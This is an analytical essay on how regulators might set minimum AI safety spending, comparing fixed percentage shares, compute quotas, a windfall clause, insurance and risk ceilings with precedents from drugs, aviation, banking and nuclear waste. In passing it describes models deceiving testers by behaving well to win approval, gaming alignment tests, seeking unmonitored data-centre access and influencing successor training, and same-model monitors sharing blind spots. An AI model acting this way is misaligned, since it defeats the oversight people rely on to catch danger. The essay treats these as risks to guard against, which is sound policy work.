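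Aircraft engineers can list most of the ways a hydraulic system might fail because people designed every part of it for a purpose. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training instead, so developers can name broad dangers, such as helping with a biological weapon or deceiving the people in charge, but can't list what would trigger them. This also makes development assurance difficult, because engineers can't trace each requirement to the part of the model that meets it.

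Drug companies are in a position more similar to that of AI developers. They often don't know which side effects to expect, and sometimes don't fully understand why a drug works. So they test it on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands, and stop if something goes wrong. AI developers could release models in stages too. The comparison is weaker for the most serious dangers, because a deceptive model might behave well during testing to win approval, which a drug can't do. A drug's side effects also mainly harm the people who take it.

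Measuring risk is easier for AI than for drugs in one respect, because tests are cheap and need no human volunteers. Three million test requests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system would fail on fewer than one in a million similar requests. However, that estimate doesn't cover criminals, who search for the rare request that works and can then use it repeatedly and share it.

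With enough users, even rare failures become frequent. If a model answered a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion would mean an average of one failure a day. Backups may also help less than they do in aircraft. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spot, like two flight computers with the same bug. A monitor trained differently by another team should be more useful.

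There are no past cases or tested parts from which to calculate the probability of a permanent loss of human control. A regulator could set a limit of one in a billion, but a developer couldn't credibly show that it had met the limit. The no-single-failure rule is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require calculating a probability. A regulator could require that no single faulty safeguard, stolen password or dishonest employee could cause a catastrophe, and check whether the backups exist.

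Lawmakers could require AI developers to get a license before releasing a model, and nothing about the technology rules this out. So far, neither the voluntary White House accord nor California's SB 53 requires such approval. A licensing agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's whole budget would cost the four developers in the earlier example about 0.5% of their combined revenue of $200bn. Staffing the agency would probably be harder than funding it, because experienced AI safety researchers are scarce and developers can pay them more.

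A licence to sell might also come too late, because a thief can steal a model before its release and developers already use their own models as agents inside the company. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before the first volunteer takes an experimental drug, and a reactor needs a licence before it runs. An AI developer could likewise need a licence before starting a very large training run or giving a new model access to the company's internal systems.

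Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. ASPE's *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, puts the average clinical phase at about 95 months, after 31 months of nonclinical work. Sertkaya and colleagues give an average of 16 months for the FDA's review alone. Gan's models of AI development assume that the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months. At that pace, if a new AI system took 16 months to review, better systems would exist long before the review ended.

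The slow pace of drug development is partly a result of regulation, not just a condition that made regulation possible, because the law requires trials. Congress could slow AI in the same way if it thought the danger justified the delay. Slow approvals make patients wait for drugs that would have helped them, and AI's users would face similar delays.

Regulators can save time by reviewing only what has changed. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA asks how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and sometimes a short statement that it has no effect is enough. This works because many changes affect only part of the aircraft. A new galley oven, for example, doesn't alter the wings. Further training can change an AI model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the purpose of that training, so a developer would need to repeat the full set of tests for each new version.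 Automated tests might take only days, but skilled people need much longer to look for deception or new ways around the safeguards.

An approval system for AI could therefore start with what regulators can already check, such as tests for known dangers, independent backups and security against theft. For dangers they can't yet measure, regulators would have no standard to determine what share of returns should go to safety. Until they have one, a minimum level of spending might be worthwhile, even though pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power don't rely on one.

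## Fixed percentages

The best-known proposal for a minimum level of safety spending is one third of R&D. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into "ensuring safety and ethical use". The same month, a group of Western and Chinese scientists who met near Oxford asked developers to commit a third of their AI R&D to safety. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in May 2024 that kept the same fraction.

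Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they chose a third instead of a fifth or a half. They describe this share as comparable to spending on capabilities. But if R&D consisted only of safety and capability research, capability research would get twice as much as safety. The two would be equal only if another third of R&D went to something else, such as designing products around existing models.

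The one-third target also covers more than preventing serious harm. Besides interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, the proposal's list of research problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many groups that AI affects. A company could spend much of its third on making hiring software fairer and still meet the target.

For a public funder, the percentage applies to its own AI research budget. A government that spends $3bn a year on AI research would have to spend $1bn of that on safety. This half of the proposal is probably easier to carry out, because a public funder has no product to launch and little reason to label capability research as safety research.

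### One quarter of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, uses a different base, a developer's total compute. The US government would require leading developers to use a minimum share of it, for example 25%, for openly published safety research, or to donate that share to outside safety non-profits. They would also have to use perhaps 70% for paying customers and other outside users, which would leave 5% for capability research. The group calls its proposals tentative and drafted them in about a week.

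The table applies these shares to the hypothetical company that spends $40bn a year on compute, assuming it doesn't buy any more.

| Use of compute | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, and idle chips | $16bn (40%) | $28bn (70%) |
| Safety research | $1.44bn (3.6%) | $10bn (25%) |
| Other research | $22.56bn (56.4%) | $2bn (5%) |

Safety would get 83% of research compute ($10bn of $12bn), compared with 6% now. The proposal to spend one third of R&D on safety would also cost this company $10bn, but that includes salaries and leaves $20bn for other research. The 25% covers only compute, and the rest of the plan nearly stops capability research.

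That is deliberate, because the AI Futures Project wants to slow development as well as make it safer. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the safety compute helps capabilities as much as an extra 5% of all compute for capability research would. It expects a fifth of the safety compute to advance capabilities, by accident or design, even after developers publish the results.

The group would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used all of it for capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the minimum to something like 25%. For the hypothetical company, 5% is $2bn of compute, 39% more than it uses for safety now. It would probably need a larger increase, because its unpublished safety work wouldn't count.

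### A share that rises with profit

The windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to donate part of any extremely large profits it makes in future. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version with rates that work like income tax bands and depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part to donate |
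|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose gross world product is $268 trillion and a company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268bn. It owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, or $24bn, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464bn. The total is $488bn, a little under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for general benefit, not to fund alignment research. They suggest uses such as retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and reducing inequality. They also want particular attention given to the harms of the AI that produced the windfall, so some of the money could go to safety. But the company would pay only after it had built AI powerful enough to earn such profits, which is too late to prevent a disaster before that point. With gross world product at about $120 trillion, a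 company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120bn, nearly twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026.

Agreeing to the clause early is cheap because the profits that would trigger it are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a 1% chance of owing $488bn a year from 2060 onwards has an expected cost today of about $650m, discounted at 10% a year. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal, since US courts judge a company's gift by what directors knew when they agreed to it. A company that later faced the full bill would have a strong reason to avoid it through creative accounting, and they accept that careful drafting could only partly remove this danger.

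The clause might still make AI safer by making victory less valuable. If the winner had to share its profits, the loser would have less to fear, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind losing less. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to a model of AI competition. They found that, assuming rivals believe the promise, companies would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race was more dangerous.

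### Laws, the White House accord and public opinion

Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act sets a percentage for safety spending. Both require developers of the most capable models to assess and manage serious risks, but let the companies decide how much to spend on this.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't appear to set a fixed percentage either. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes internal controls, risk reviews, outside auditors, and boards of directors that read the auditors' reports themselves. Published accounts of the accord mention no minimum amount of money or compute for safety.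 No one could enforce such a minimum through the accord anyway, because it is voluntary, or "morally binding" as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and Gan notes that it sets no penalties.

Surveys show support for giving safety more priority, but not for any particular percentage. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. About 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more, up from about half in a similar survey in 2016. Only around 15% of invited researchers took part, so the result could overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer.

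The public seems to agree. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. However, the Gallup question was about rules rather than budgets. A researcher who wants "more" could also be satisfied with 8% of R&D or could want 50%.

### Simple to check and hard to cut

Supporters can argue that a fixed share is simple, is hard for managers to cut under pressure, grows with the industry, and binds rivals equally.

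A simple rule helps keep both governments and companies honest. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed share of compute applies to every leading developer, so officials can't easily use it to punish a company they dislike. A regulator that relies on expert estimates of risk has more room for favouritism, and outsiders would struggle to prove that an estimate was biased. But a fixed share is simple only after someone has chosen the base and decided what counts as safety, and either choice can change the required spending severalfold.

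A legal minimum also protects safety teams inside a company. When chips are scarce during a product launch, a manager can argue that safety experiments could wait another month. OpenAI's 20% pledge gave its alignment team little protection against such delays because no outsider could enforce it. With a legal minimum, the company would risk a penalty if it kept postponing the work.

One risk of setting a minimum is that it becomes the normal amount. In 2013 India passed a law asking large companies to spend at least 2% of their average profits on social causes. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018) that companies spending less than 2% raised their spending, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut theirs.

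Suppose three AI developers each have an R&D budget of $30bn and spend 4%, 8% and 15% of it on safety, a total of $8.1bn. If a law sets a minimum of 10%, the total rises to $10.5bn if the third developer stays at 15%, but only to $9bn if it drops to 10% like the others. Lawmakers could forbid developers to go below their previous year's share, but then a careful developer would be wary of raising its share.

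### Growth in revenue and growth in danger

A fixed percentage of revenue yields more money as AI companies grow, so lawmakers don't have to vote on a new amount every year. Four percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.9bn in May 2026 to $2.6bn in July. The automatic increase is useful if AI becomes more dangerous as companies earn more from it.

But a company's revenue can easily be a poor guide to the danger it creates. A company can double its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many accountants, while a company with no revenue may be training a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. In the example of four developers with combined revenue of $200bn, the best total safety spending for society is $23bn, or 11.5% of one year's revenue. If revenue doubled while the danger stayed the same, a fixed 11.5% would require $46bn. The extra $23bn would cut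 the risk from 1% to 0.1%, a reduction worth only $9bn.

The R&D budget tracks danger more closely because it pays for new models before they earn anything. But if a developer finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the compute and keeps the savings, its required safety spending falls.

Timing is another problem. The AI Futures Project thinks that if capability research were limited to a constant percentage of compute, most of the extra time gained would come while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research. Gan finds that a constant safety share costs little unless safety work also speeds up capability research, but this doesn't resolve the timing problem because Gan compares constant shares only with one another.

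Safety budgets can also grow faster than the supply of good projects. To reach one third of R&D, the hypothetical company would have to find $8bn of extra safety work in a field that is already short of experienced researchers. If the law required all of it in the first year, managers would approve weak projects and run unnecessarily large experiments. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% over five years, or four percentage points a year, would give new researchers time to learn the work.

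Letting companies donate compute also helps, up to a point. If the hypothetical company had to use $10bn of compute for safety and its own staff could use only $3bn well, it could give away $7bn. That is 175 times the $40m that Open Philanthropy planned for its 2025 round of technical safety grants. Non-profits would need many more engineers to use that much.

### Equal shares for rivals

The strongest argument for a legal share over a voluntary one is that a common minimum reduces the competitive disadvantage of investing in safety. If all developers have to move chips to safety at the same time, none gains an advantage over another, at least among the companies the law covers.

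Whether a fixed percentage burdens developers equally depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose two developers have the same amount of compute, but one uses 60% of it for research and the other only 30%, and neither yet does any safety research. If both must spend at least 25% of all their compute on safety and take it from research, the first keeps 35% for capability research and the second keeps 5%. The developer that was racing harder ends up much further ahead. If the minimum is a third of research compute instead, they keep 40% and 20%, and their relative positions don't change. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers also solves the problem, since after the 25% for safety it leaves both developers with 5%.

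American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped entirely, partly because they learn a lot from American models. A US safety share could therefore work for a while without an international agreement, but lawmakers would face pressure to lower it as the gap closed.

An equal safety share doesn't stop the race either. Developers can respond by taking more compute from customers and speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, this response undid part of the benefit.

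### Relabelling

The best evidence on relabelling comes from Chinese companies. China taxes most corporate profits at 25% but charges 15% to companies that qualify as high-tech. To qualify, a company has to spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D. From 2008 this was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

This gives companies just below the line a strong reason to cheat. Suppose a medium-sized company has sales of 100m yuan, profits of 20m and R&D of 3.5m. It needs 4m of R&D to qualify for the lower rate, which would save it 2m a year. It could spend another 500,000 yuan on research, or it could relabel 500,000 yuan of office costs as R&D.

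In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues used tax records to find out which companies had relabelled other expenses as R&D. An unusually large number reported R&D just above the minimum needed for the tax cut at their size. Their other administrative expenses dropped at the same point, which suggests that some had relabelled those expenses. They used a model of how companies respond to the tax cut to estimate that relabelling made up 24% of reported R&D.

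So the rule produced a good deal of real research as well as false reporting. The paper also found that when relabelling is common, a threshold like this one works better than an R&D tax credit. That is mildly encouraging for a minimum safety share.

AI developers could probably relabel more than a quarter. An accountant can tell office spending from laboratory spending, but training a model to follow instructions is both safety work and product development. Reclassifying $3bn of such training as safety work would take the hypothetical company more than a third of the way to the one-third target. However, a regulator of the most capable AI would have only a handful of companies to watch, whereas Chinese tax officials had to check many thousands.

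### Making developers publish

The AI Futures Project would largely avoid disputes over what counts as safety by requiring developers to publish, by default, the results and code of everything they run on their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

Suppose a capability project uses $100m of compute and would earn the developer $300m if it kept the result secret, but only $60m if rivals had it too. A safety project using the same amount would earn $20m. Disguising the capability project as safety would then gain the developer $280m without a publication rule, but only $40m with one.

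The incentive shrinks but doesn't disappear. The developer has to use the $100m of compute anyway, so it will still prefer published capability research if that benefits the company even slightly more than published safety research. The risk is greatest for discoveries that work best on the developer's own models, since rivals can't make full use of them.

In the extreme case of Gan's model of racing, every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. None can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The AI Futures Project's domestic plan is much more limited, because capability research outside the safety compute stays secret. Gan also warns that real publication is delayed and that foreign rivals can read it.

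Requiring safety researchers to publish all the code and methods they work with would make their research less relevant. They learn most about a company's models by working with the code and methods it actually uses, but the company would deny them access if they had to publish everything. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes exceptions that auditors approve in advance, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could also ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.

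Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A team that finds a way around a model's protections against helping with biological weapons should tell the developer, and perhaps other developers, before publishing. An exception for such work would be sensible, but each exception gives companies another way to hide capability research, and auditors would again have to judge what the research was for.

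The group thinks another scheme is about as good as this one. Under it, auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate what the developer could gain from any capability discoveries, and the government would adjust the minimum based on their findings. Developers could keep their secrets, but the rule would be much less simple.

A publication rule also turns safety research into a public good, so developers don't each have to pay for the same experiments.

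### The Human Genome Project's 5%

The Human Genome Project, which read nearly all of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, set aside a fixed share of its budget to study its own ethical and social consequences. James Watson, the first head of the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the plan in 1988. The share began at about 3%, but the NIH later raised its own to 5%, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, set aside 3%. The project cost roughly $3bn, so these shares come to between $90m and $150m.

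The money built up a research field that had barely existed. Scholars studied who should see a person's genetic test results and whether insurers would refuse people with genes that raise their risk of disease. Their work informed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars US health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. The 5% minimum has outlasted the project, which supports the claim that a fixed share is hard to cut.

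It also shows that a budget achieves little without authority. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives complained that the programme had no good way to turn its research into policy. Its researchers could publish a paper on genetic discrimination but couldn't make an insurer change its rules, and Congress didn't act until 2008. An AI safety team with a third of the R&D budget would have the same problem if executives could release a model despite its findings.

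The genome programme's share came out of public budgets, and the agencies weren't trying to beat a competitor by spending less on ethics, which made the share easier to maintain. Reviewers could also tell spending on a study of insurance law from spending on a DNA sequencing machine, so the agencies could hardly have relabelled one as the other.

### The nuclear waste fee

The US nuclear waste fee shows that a reliable income doesn't guarantee results. Under a 1982 law, reactor owners paid the government 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, and in return the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. A reactor that sold 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $50 each would have paid $8m, or 2% of its revenue.

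A reactor that produces more electricity also produces more waste, so the fee on electricity tracked the amount of waste better than a share of revenue would have. But the rate never changed, and by 2014 inflation had cut the value of 0.1 cent by more than half.

Even so, the program didn't run out of money. The fee brought in about $750m a year by the end, and with interest the fund now holds more than $40bn, but the country still has no permanent repository for this waste. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, and Nevada fought the decision for decades. The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010, and Congress stopped funding it soon afterwards. After a court ruled against the government, the Energy Department cut the fee to zero in 2014.

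The government collected the fee automatically, but Congress had to approve the programme's budget every year, under the same limits as other spending, while the unspent fees made the federal deficit look smaller. Lawmakers who set up a similar fund for AI safety would need to let its managers spend the money without asking Congress each time. No amount of money could make Nevada accept the waste, so lawmakers would also need to give the AI fund's managers work they could actually carry out.

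Paying the fee also made the government legally responsible for the waste. When it failed to collect the fuel, the owners sued, and taxpayers have since paid them more than $10bn in damages. An AI developer that had spent its required third on safety might likewise tell a court that it had done its part. A law that sets a safety share should therefore state that meeting that share is no defence if the developer's model causes a disaster.

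## Budgets set by risk

A risk-weighted budget requires a developer to spend more on safety when its next model is estimated to be more dangerous. Under a fixed percentage, the developer owes the same share whether that model is harmless or could help somebody make a virus.

Regulators could tie safety budgets to risk in three ways. They could estimate how dangerous a model would be without precautions and set a minimum safety budget to match. They could impose a risk charge, a fee for whatever risk remains after the developer's safety work. Or they could set a risk ceiling, the highest risk they will accept, and let the developer decide how much to spend to stay under it.

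### Five times the risk, three times the money

In the running example, a disaster costs the developer and everyone else $1,000bn in total, and spending *X* billion dollars multiplies the risk by e^(−*X*/10). If the risk starts at *p*, one more dollar prevents 100*p* × e^(−*X*/10) dollars of expected harm. Society should stop when that equals $1, which gives

*X* = 10 × ln(100*p*)

A 2% risk therefore justifies $6.9bn and a 10% risk justifies $23.0bn, so the best budget grows only about threefold when the risk grows fivefold. The last column of the table shows what a developer would pay if the regulator started from the best budget for a 2% risk and raised it in proportion to the risk.

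| Risk before safety spending | Best spending | Spending in proportion to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $3.5bn |
| 2% | $6.9bn | $6.9bn |
| 5% | $16.1bn | $17.3bn |
| 10% | $23.0bn | $34.7bn |
| 20% | $30.0bn | $69.3bn |

On this curve, halving the risk costs $6.9bn at any starting level. Once the risk is down to 1%, another halving would prevent only $5bn of expected harm, so it isn't worth the money. A model that starts at 2% needs one halving to reach 1%, and a model that starts at 10% needs a little over three. For the 10% model, the proportional rule would make the developer spend $11.6bn more than it takes to reach 1%, and the extra spending would prevent only $6.9bn of expected harm.

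If the regulator knows all these numbers, it doesn't matter much which of three methods it picks, because they all lead to the same budget. For a model that starts at 10% risk, the regulator could require $23.0bn of spending, cap the risk at 1%, or charge the developer $8bn for each percentage point of remaining risk, on top of the $2bn per point the developer already stands to lose.

They lead to different results when the regulator is wrong. Suppose safety research is half as effective as expected, so that halving the risk costs $13.9bn.

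| Rule | Safety spending | Risk left | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required spending of $23.0bn | $23.0bn | 3.2% | $54.6bn |
| Charge of $8bn per percentage point | $32.2bn | 2% | $52.2bn |
| Ceiling of 1% | $46.1bn | 1% | $56.1bn |

The charge does best because the developer can respond to what it learns about its own research. It is also easier to collect than damages from a bankrupt company, since the developer can afford to pay $16bn beforehand for the remaining two percentage points of risk. However, the charge requires someone to measure that remaining risk.

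### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Bank regulators have used risk weights since 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that a bank's capital should equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Capital is funding, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb losses. The committee gave company loans a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50% and most rich countries' government bonds 0%. A bank therefore needed $8m of capital for $100m of company loans, $4m for $100m of mortgages and nothing for the bonds.

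Proportional weights make sense for bank capital because banks hold it to cover losses, and expected losses rise in proportion to risk. AI regulators shouldn't copy those weights, because safety spending is meant to prevent losses rather than cover them.

The classes were crude. A loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to fill each class with its riskiest loans. In 2004 the committee agreed to let large banks estimate credit risk with their own models, if supervisors approved.

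Banks' own risk estimates tended to favour the banks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it by more. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for one trading office that cut the estimate of a bad day's losses from $132m to $66m. The office lost more than $6bn that year, and investigators later found a spreadsheet error in the model. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported on a test in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio by two percentage points in either direction for some banks.

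After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised capital requirements and added a minimum of 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk weights. In 2017 it also required banks that use their own models to count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard weights give. If the standard weights give $100bn and the bank's models give $50bn, the bank has to use $72.5bn, which raises its minimum capital at 8% from $4bn to $5.8bn. Regulators could likewise set a flat minimum for AI developers' safety budgets and limit how far a developer's own risk estimates can lower the risk-based budget.

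Deposit insurance went through a similar change. In the 1980s every US savings institution paid the same rate for federal insurance, even those that were nearly insolvent and taking big risks with insured deposits. Dealing with the failed institutions cost taxpayers more than $120bn. Congress ordered risk-based premiums in 1991, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sorted banks into nine classes based on their capital and their supervisors' ratings. Under the rates it set for 2023, the safest banks pay 2.5 cents a year for each $100 of assets minus capital, and the riskiest large banks pay up to 42 cents.

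From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing for FDIC deposit insurance, because few banks were failing and the law largely barred the FDIC from charging sound banks while its fund was at its target level. By the end of 2009 the fund had a deficit of $20.9bn. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so a charge based on past losses would also start at zero.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance priced by risk works like a risk charge, and a law could require developers to buy it. But insured companies may become careless, which economists call moral hazard. If an insurer covered the developer's own $200bn loss for a fixed premium, the developer would have no financial reason to spend on safety.

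Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can help only if companies are already taking too little care, and Trout thinks AI developers are, especially with catastrophic risks.

Insurers then have to work to reduce the risk. They can monitor a company, make it bear part of each loss, refuse cover until it improves its practices, and pay for safety research that helps all their clients. Some have done these things in other industries. Others have underpriced cover to win business from rivals, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information that could be used against them in court.

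Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that developers could meet with a cheap policy. He wants a narrow one covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, with a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, so that no rival could undercut it. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would lose money if another were careless. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with the developer.

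He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law. Insurers may even be moving away from covering AI, since major ones have tried to exclude it from ordinary corporate policies. A mutual would have problems of its own, because developers would have to open their systems to an insurer that their competitors partly own.

The size of the cover limits how much insurance can raise safety spending. If the developer in the example had to carry $50bn of cover for harm to others, and the premium tracked its remaining risk exactly, its best safety spending would rise from $6.9bn to $9.2bn. That would still leave a risk of 4%, when the best level for society is 1%. Even $50bn is about three times what the whole US nuclear pool could pay. Insurance also doesn't help with extinction risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim, so insurers have no reason to charge for it.

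### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best way to regulate the most capable AI, although it would take longer to prepare than minimum compute shares and be harder to run well. The US government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each developer as that developer's employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from a developer's planned work over a set period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every developer, and compare it with the ceiling.

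The group offers a ceiling of 1% a month as an example. It assumes three developers and, using the figures Gan borrowed, 18 months of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It guesses that the ceiling could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

If three developers each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 42%, close to the 40% total. But the ceiling is meant to slow development, which would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same 1% ceiling would allow a 60% chance, and the regulator would have to lower it to about 0.57% a month to hold the total at 40%. The group would also allow more than the average in later months, when it expects the danger to be higher.

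The AI Futures Project admits that 1% is "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. It thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve. A developer would need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if it catches a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The assessors would also need some reason to believe managers would follow those plans.

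A ceiling on risk gives developers a reason to take steps that a spending rule might not count as safety spending, such as switching to a method that is ten times less efficient but safer, or withdrawing a model they caught trying to influence its successor's training. A developer with strong evidence of safety could also move faster, which a fixed share of compute wouldn't allow.

Whether a developer has to stop can depend on how the regulator combines the estimates. If three assessors put a developer's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, the developer has to stop if the regulator uses the mean (1.2%) but can continue if it uses the median (0.5%). Developers would lobby hard over who the assessors were and how much weight each one's estimate got, and the group expects them to press the assessors for lower estimates too.

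Another concern, raised by the AI Futures Project, is that the ceiling would reward developers for keeping next month's risk low without giving them enough reason to do research that would take years to produce results. A budget tied to current risk has the same problem. In Gan's model, the most valuable safety work comes early, while the models are still fairly weak, which is when a risk-weighted budget would be smallest.

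### Whether anybody can estimate the risk

Setting a budget this way requires an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, debate for months. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. If two assessors disagreed that much about the disaster in the running example, one would set a budget of $11.0bn and the other would set a budget of zero.

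Moderate errors in estimating risk do less harm than might be expected. If the true risk is 10% and the regulator thinks it is 5%, it requires $16.1bn instead of $23.0bn, and society ends up only $3.1bn worse off. Large errors are expensive, especially underestimates. A regulator that thinks a 10% risk is 1% requires nothing and costs society $67bn, while one that thinks a 1% risk is 10% wastes $14bn. A regulator that is very unsure should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

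A regulator would also need an estimate of the risk from one company's models over the next few months, not from AI in general over a century. The nearest thing is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which gives its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the danger has grown, but not by how much. The formula gives a budget of zero if "low" means 0.1%, and $6.9bn if it means 2%.

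METR published an outside review of the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

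A risk-weighted budget is a problem if the risk is low because the models are limited. The risk estimate may become wrong as soon as a more capable model arrives, and the method that produced it might not detect the change.

More access helps reviewers, but it can still leave them uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

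Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. It is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because self-improving AI could suddenly become much more capable. Cotra would rather have outside investigators publish far more evidence than certify claims too vague to check. Setting a monthly ceiling requires the kind of number she thinks nobody can yet defend.

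### When developers disagree about the danger

Developers may not believe a regulator's estimate, even if it is a good one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; first circulated in 2023) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. If the government taxes the developer for harm after it happens, the developer underestimates the tax it will owe and releases AI systems that society would hold back.

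In the running example, a developer that would have to pay the full $1,000bn, but believes the risk is 2% when it is really 10%, spends $6.9bn on safety instead of $23.0bn. The true risk then falls only to 5%.

The government could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate. This nearly works in the example. The developer still underestimates its own $200bn loss, but the charge for the other $800bn doesn't depend on the developer's estimate, so it spends $21.3bn. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the charge can be exactly right only if the government also corrects for the developer's optimism, both about its own losses and about what it will learn from early testing. Since optimists would pay more, every developer would claim to be a pessimist, and the government can't observe their real beliefs.

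Their solution is to drop the tax and have the regulator decide whether an AI system can go straight to the public or has to start with a limited number of users. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their theoretical model, this works whatever the developer believes. It works less well for a system that behaves safely during the trial but not afterward, or for irreversible harm. The theoretical model also has only one developer, so it leaves out any race between developers.

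The recommendation has also changed over time. A 2023 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo), found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The result that taxes fall short when beliefs differ seems more secure than any one replacement for taxes.

### Crude classes

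A supporter of risk-weighted budgets could reply that regulators can set them without a precise probability if they can tell more dangerous developers from less dangerous ones better than chance, as the FDIC does with banks.

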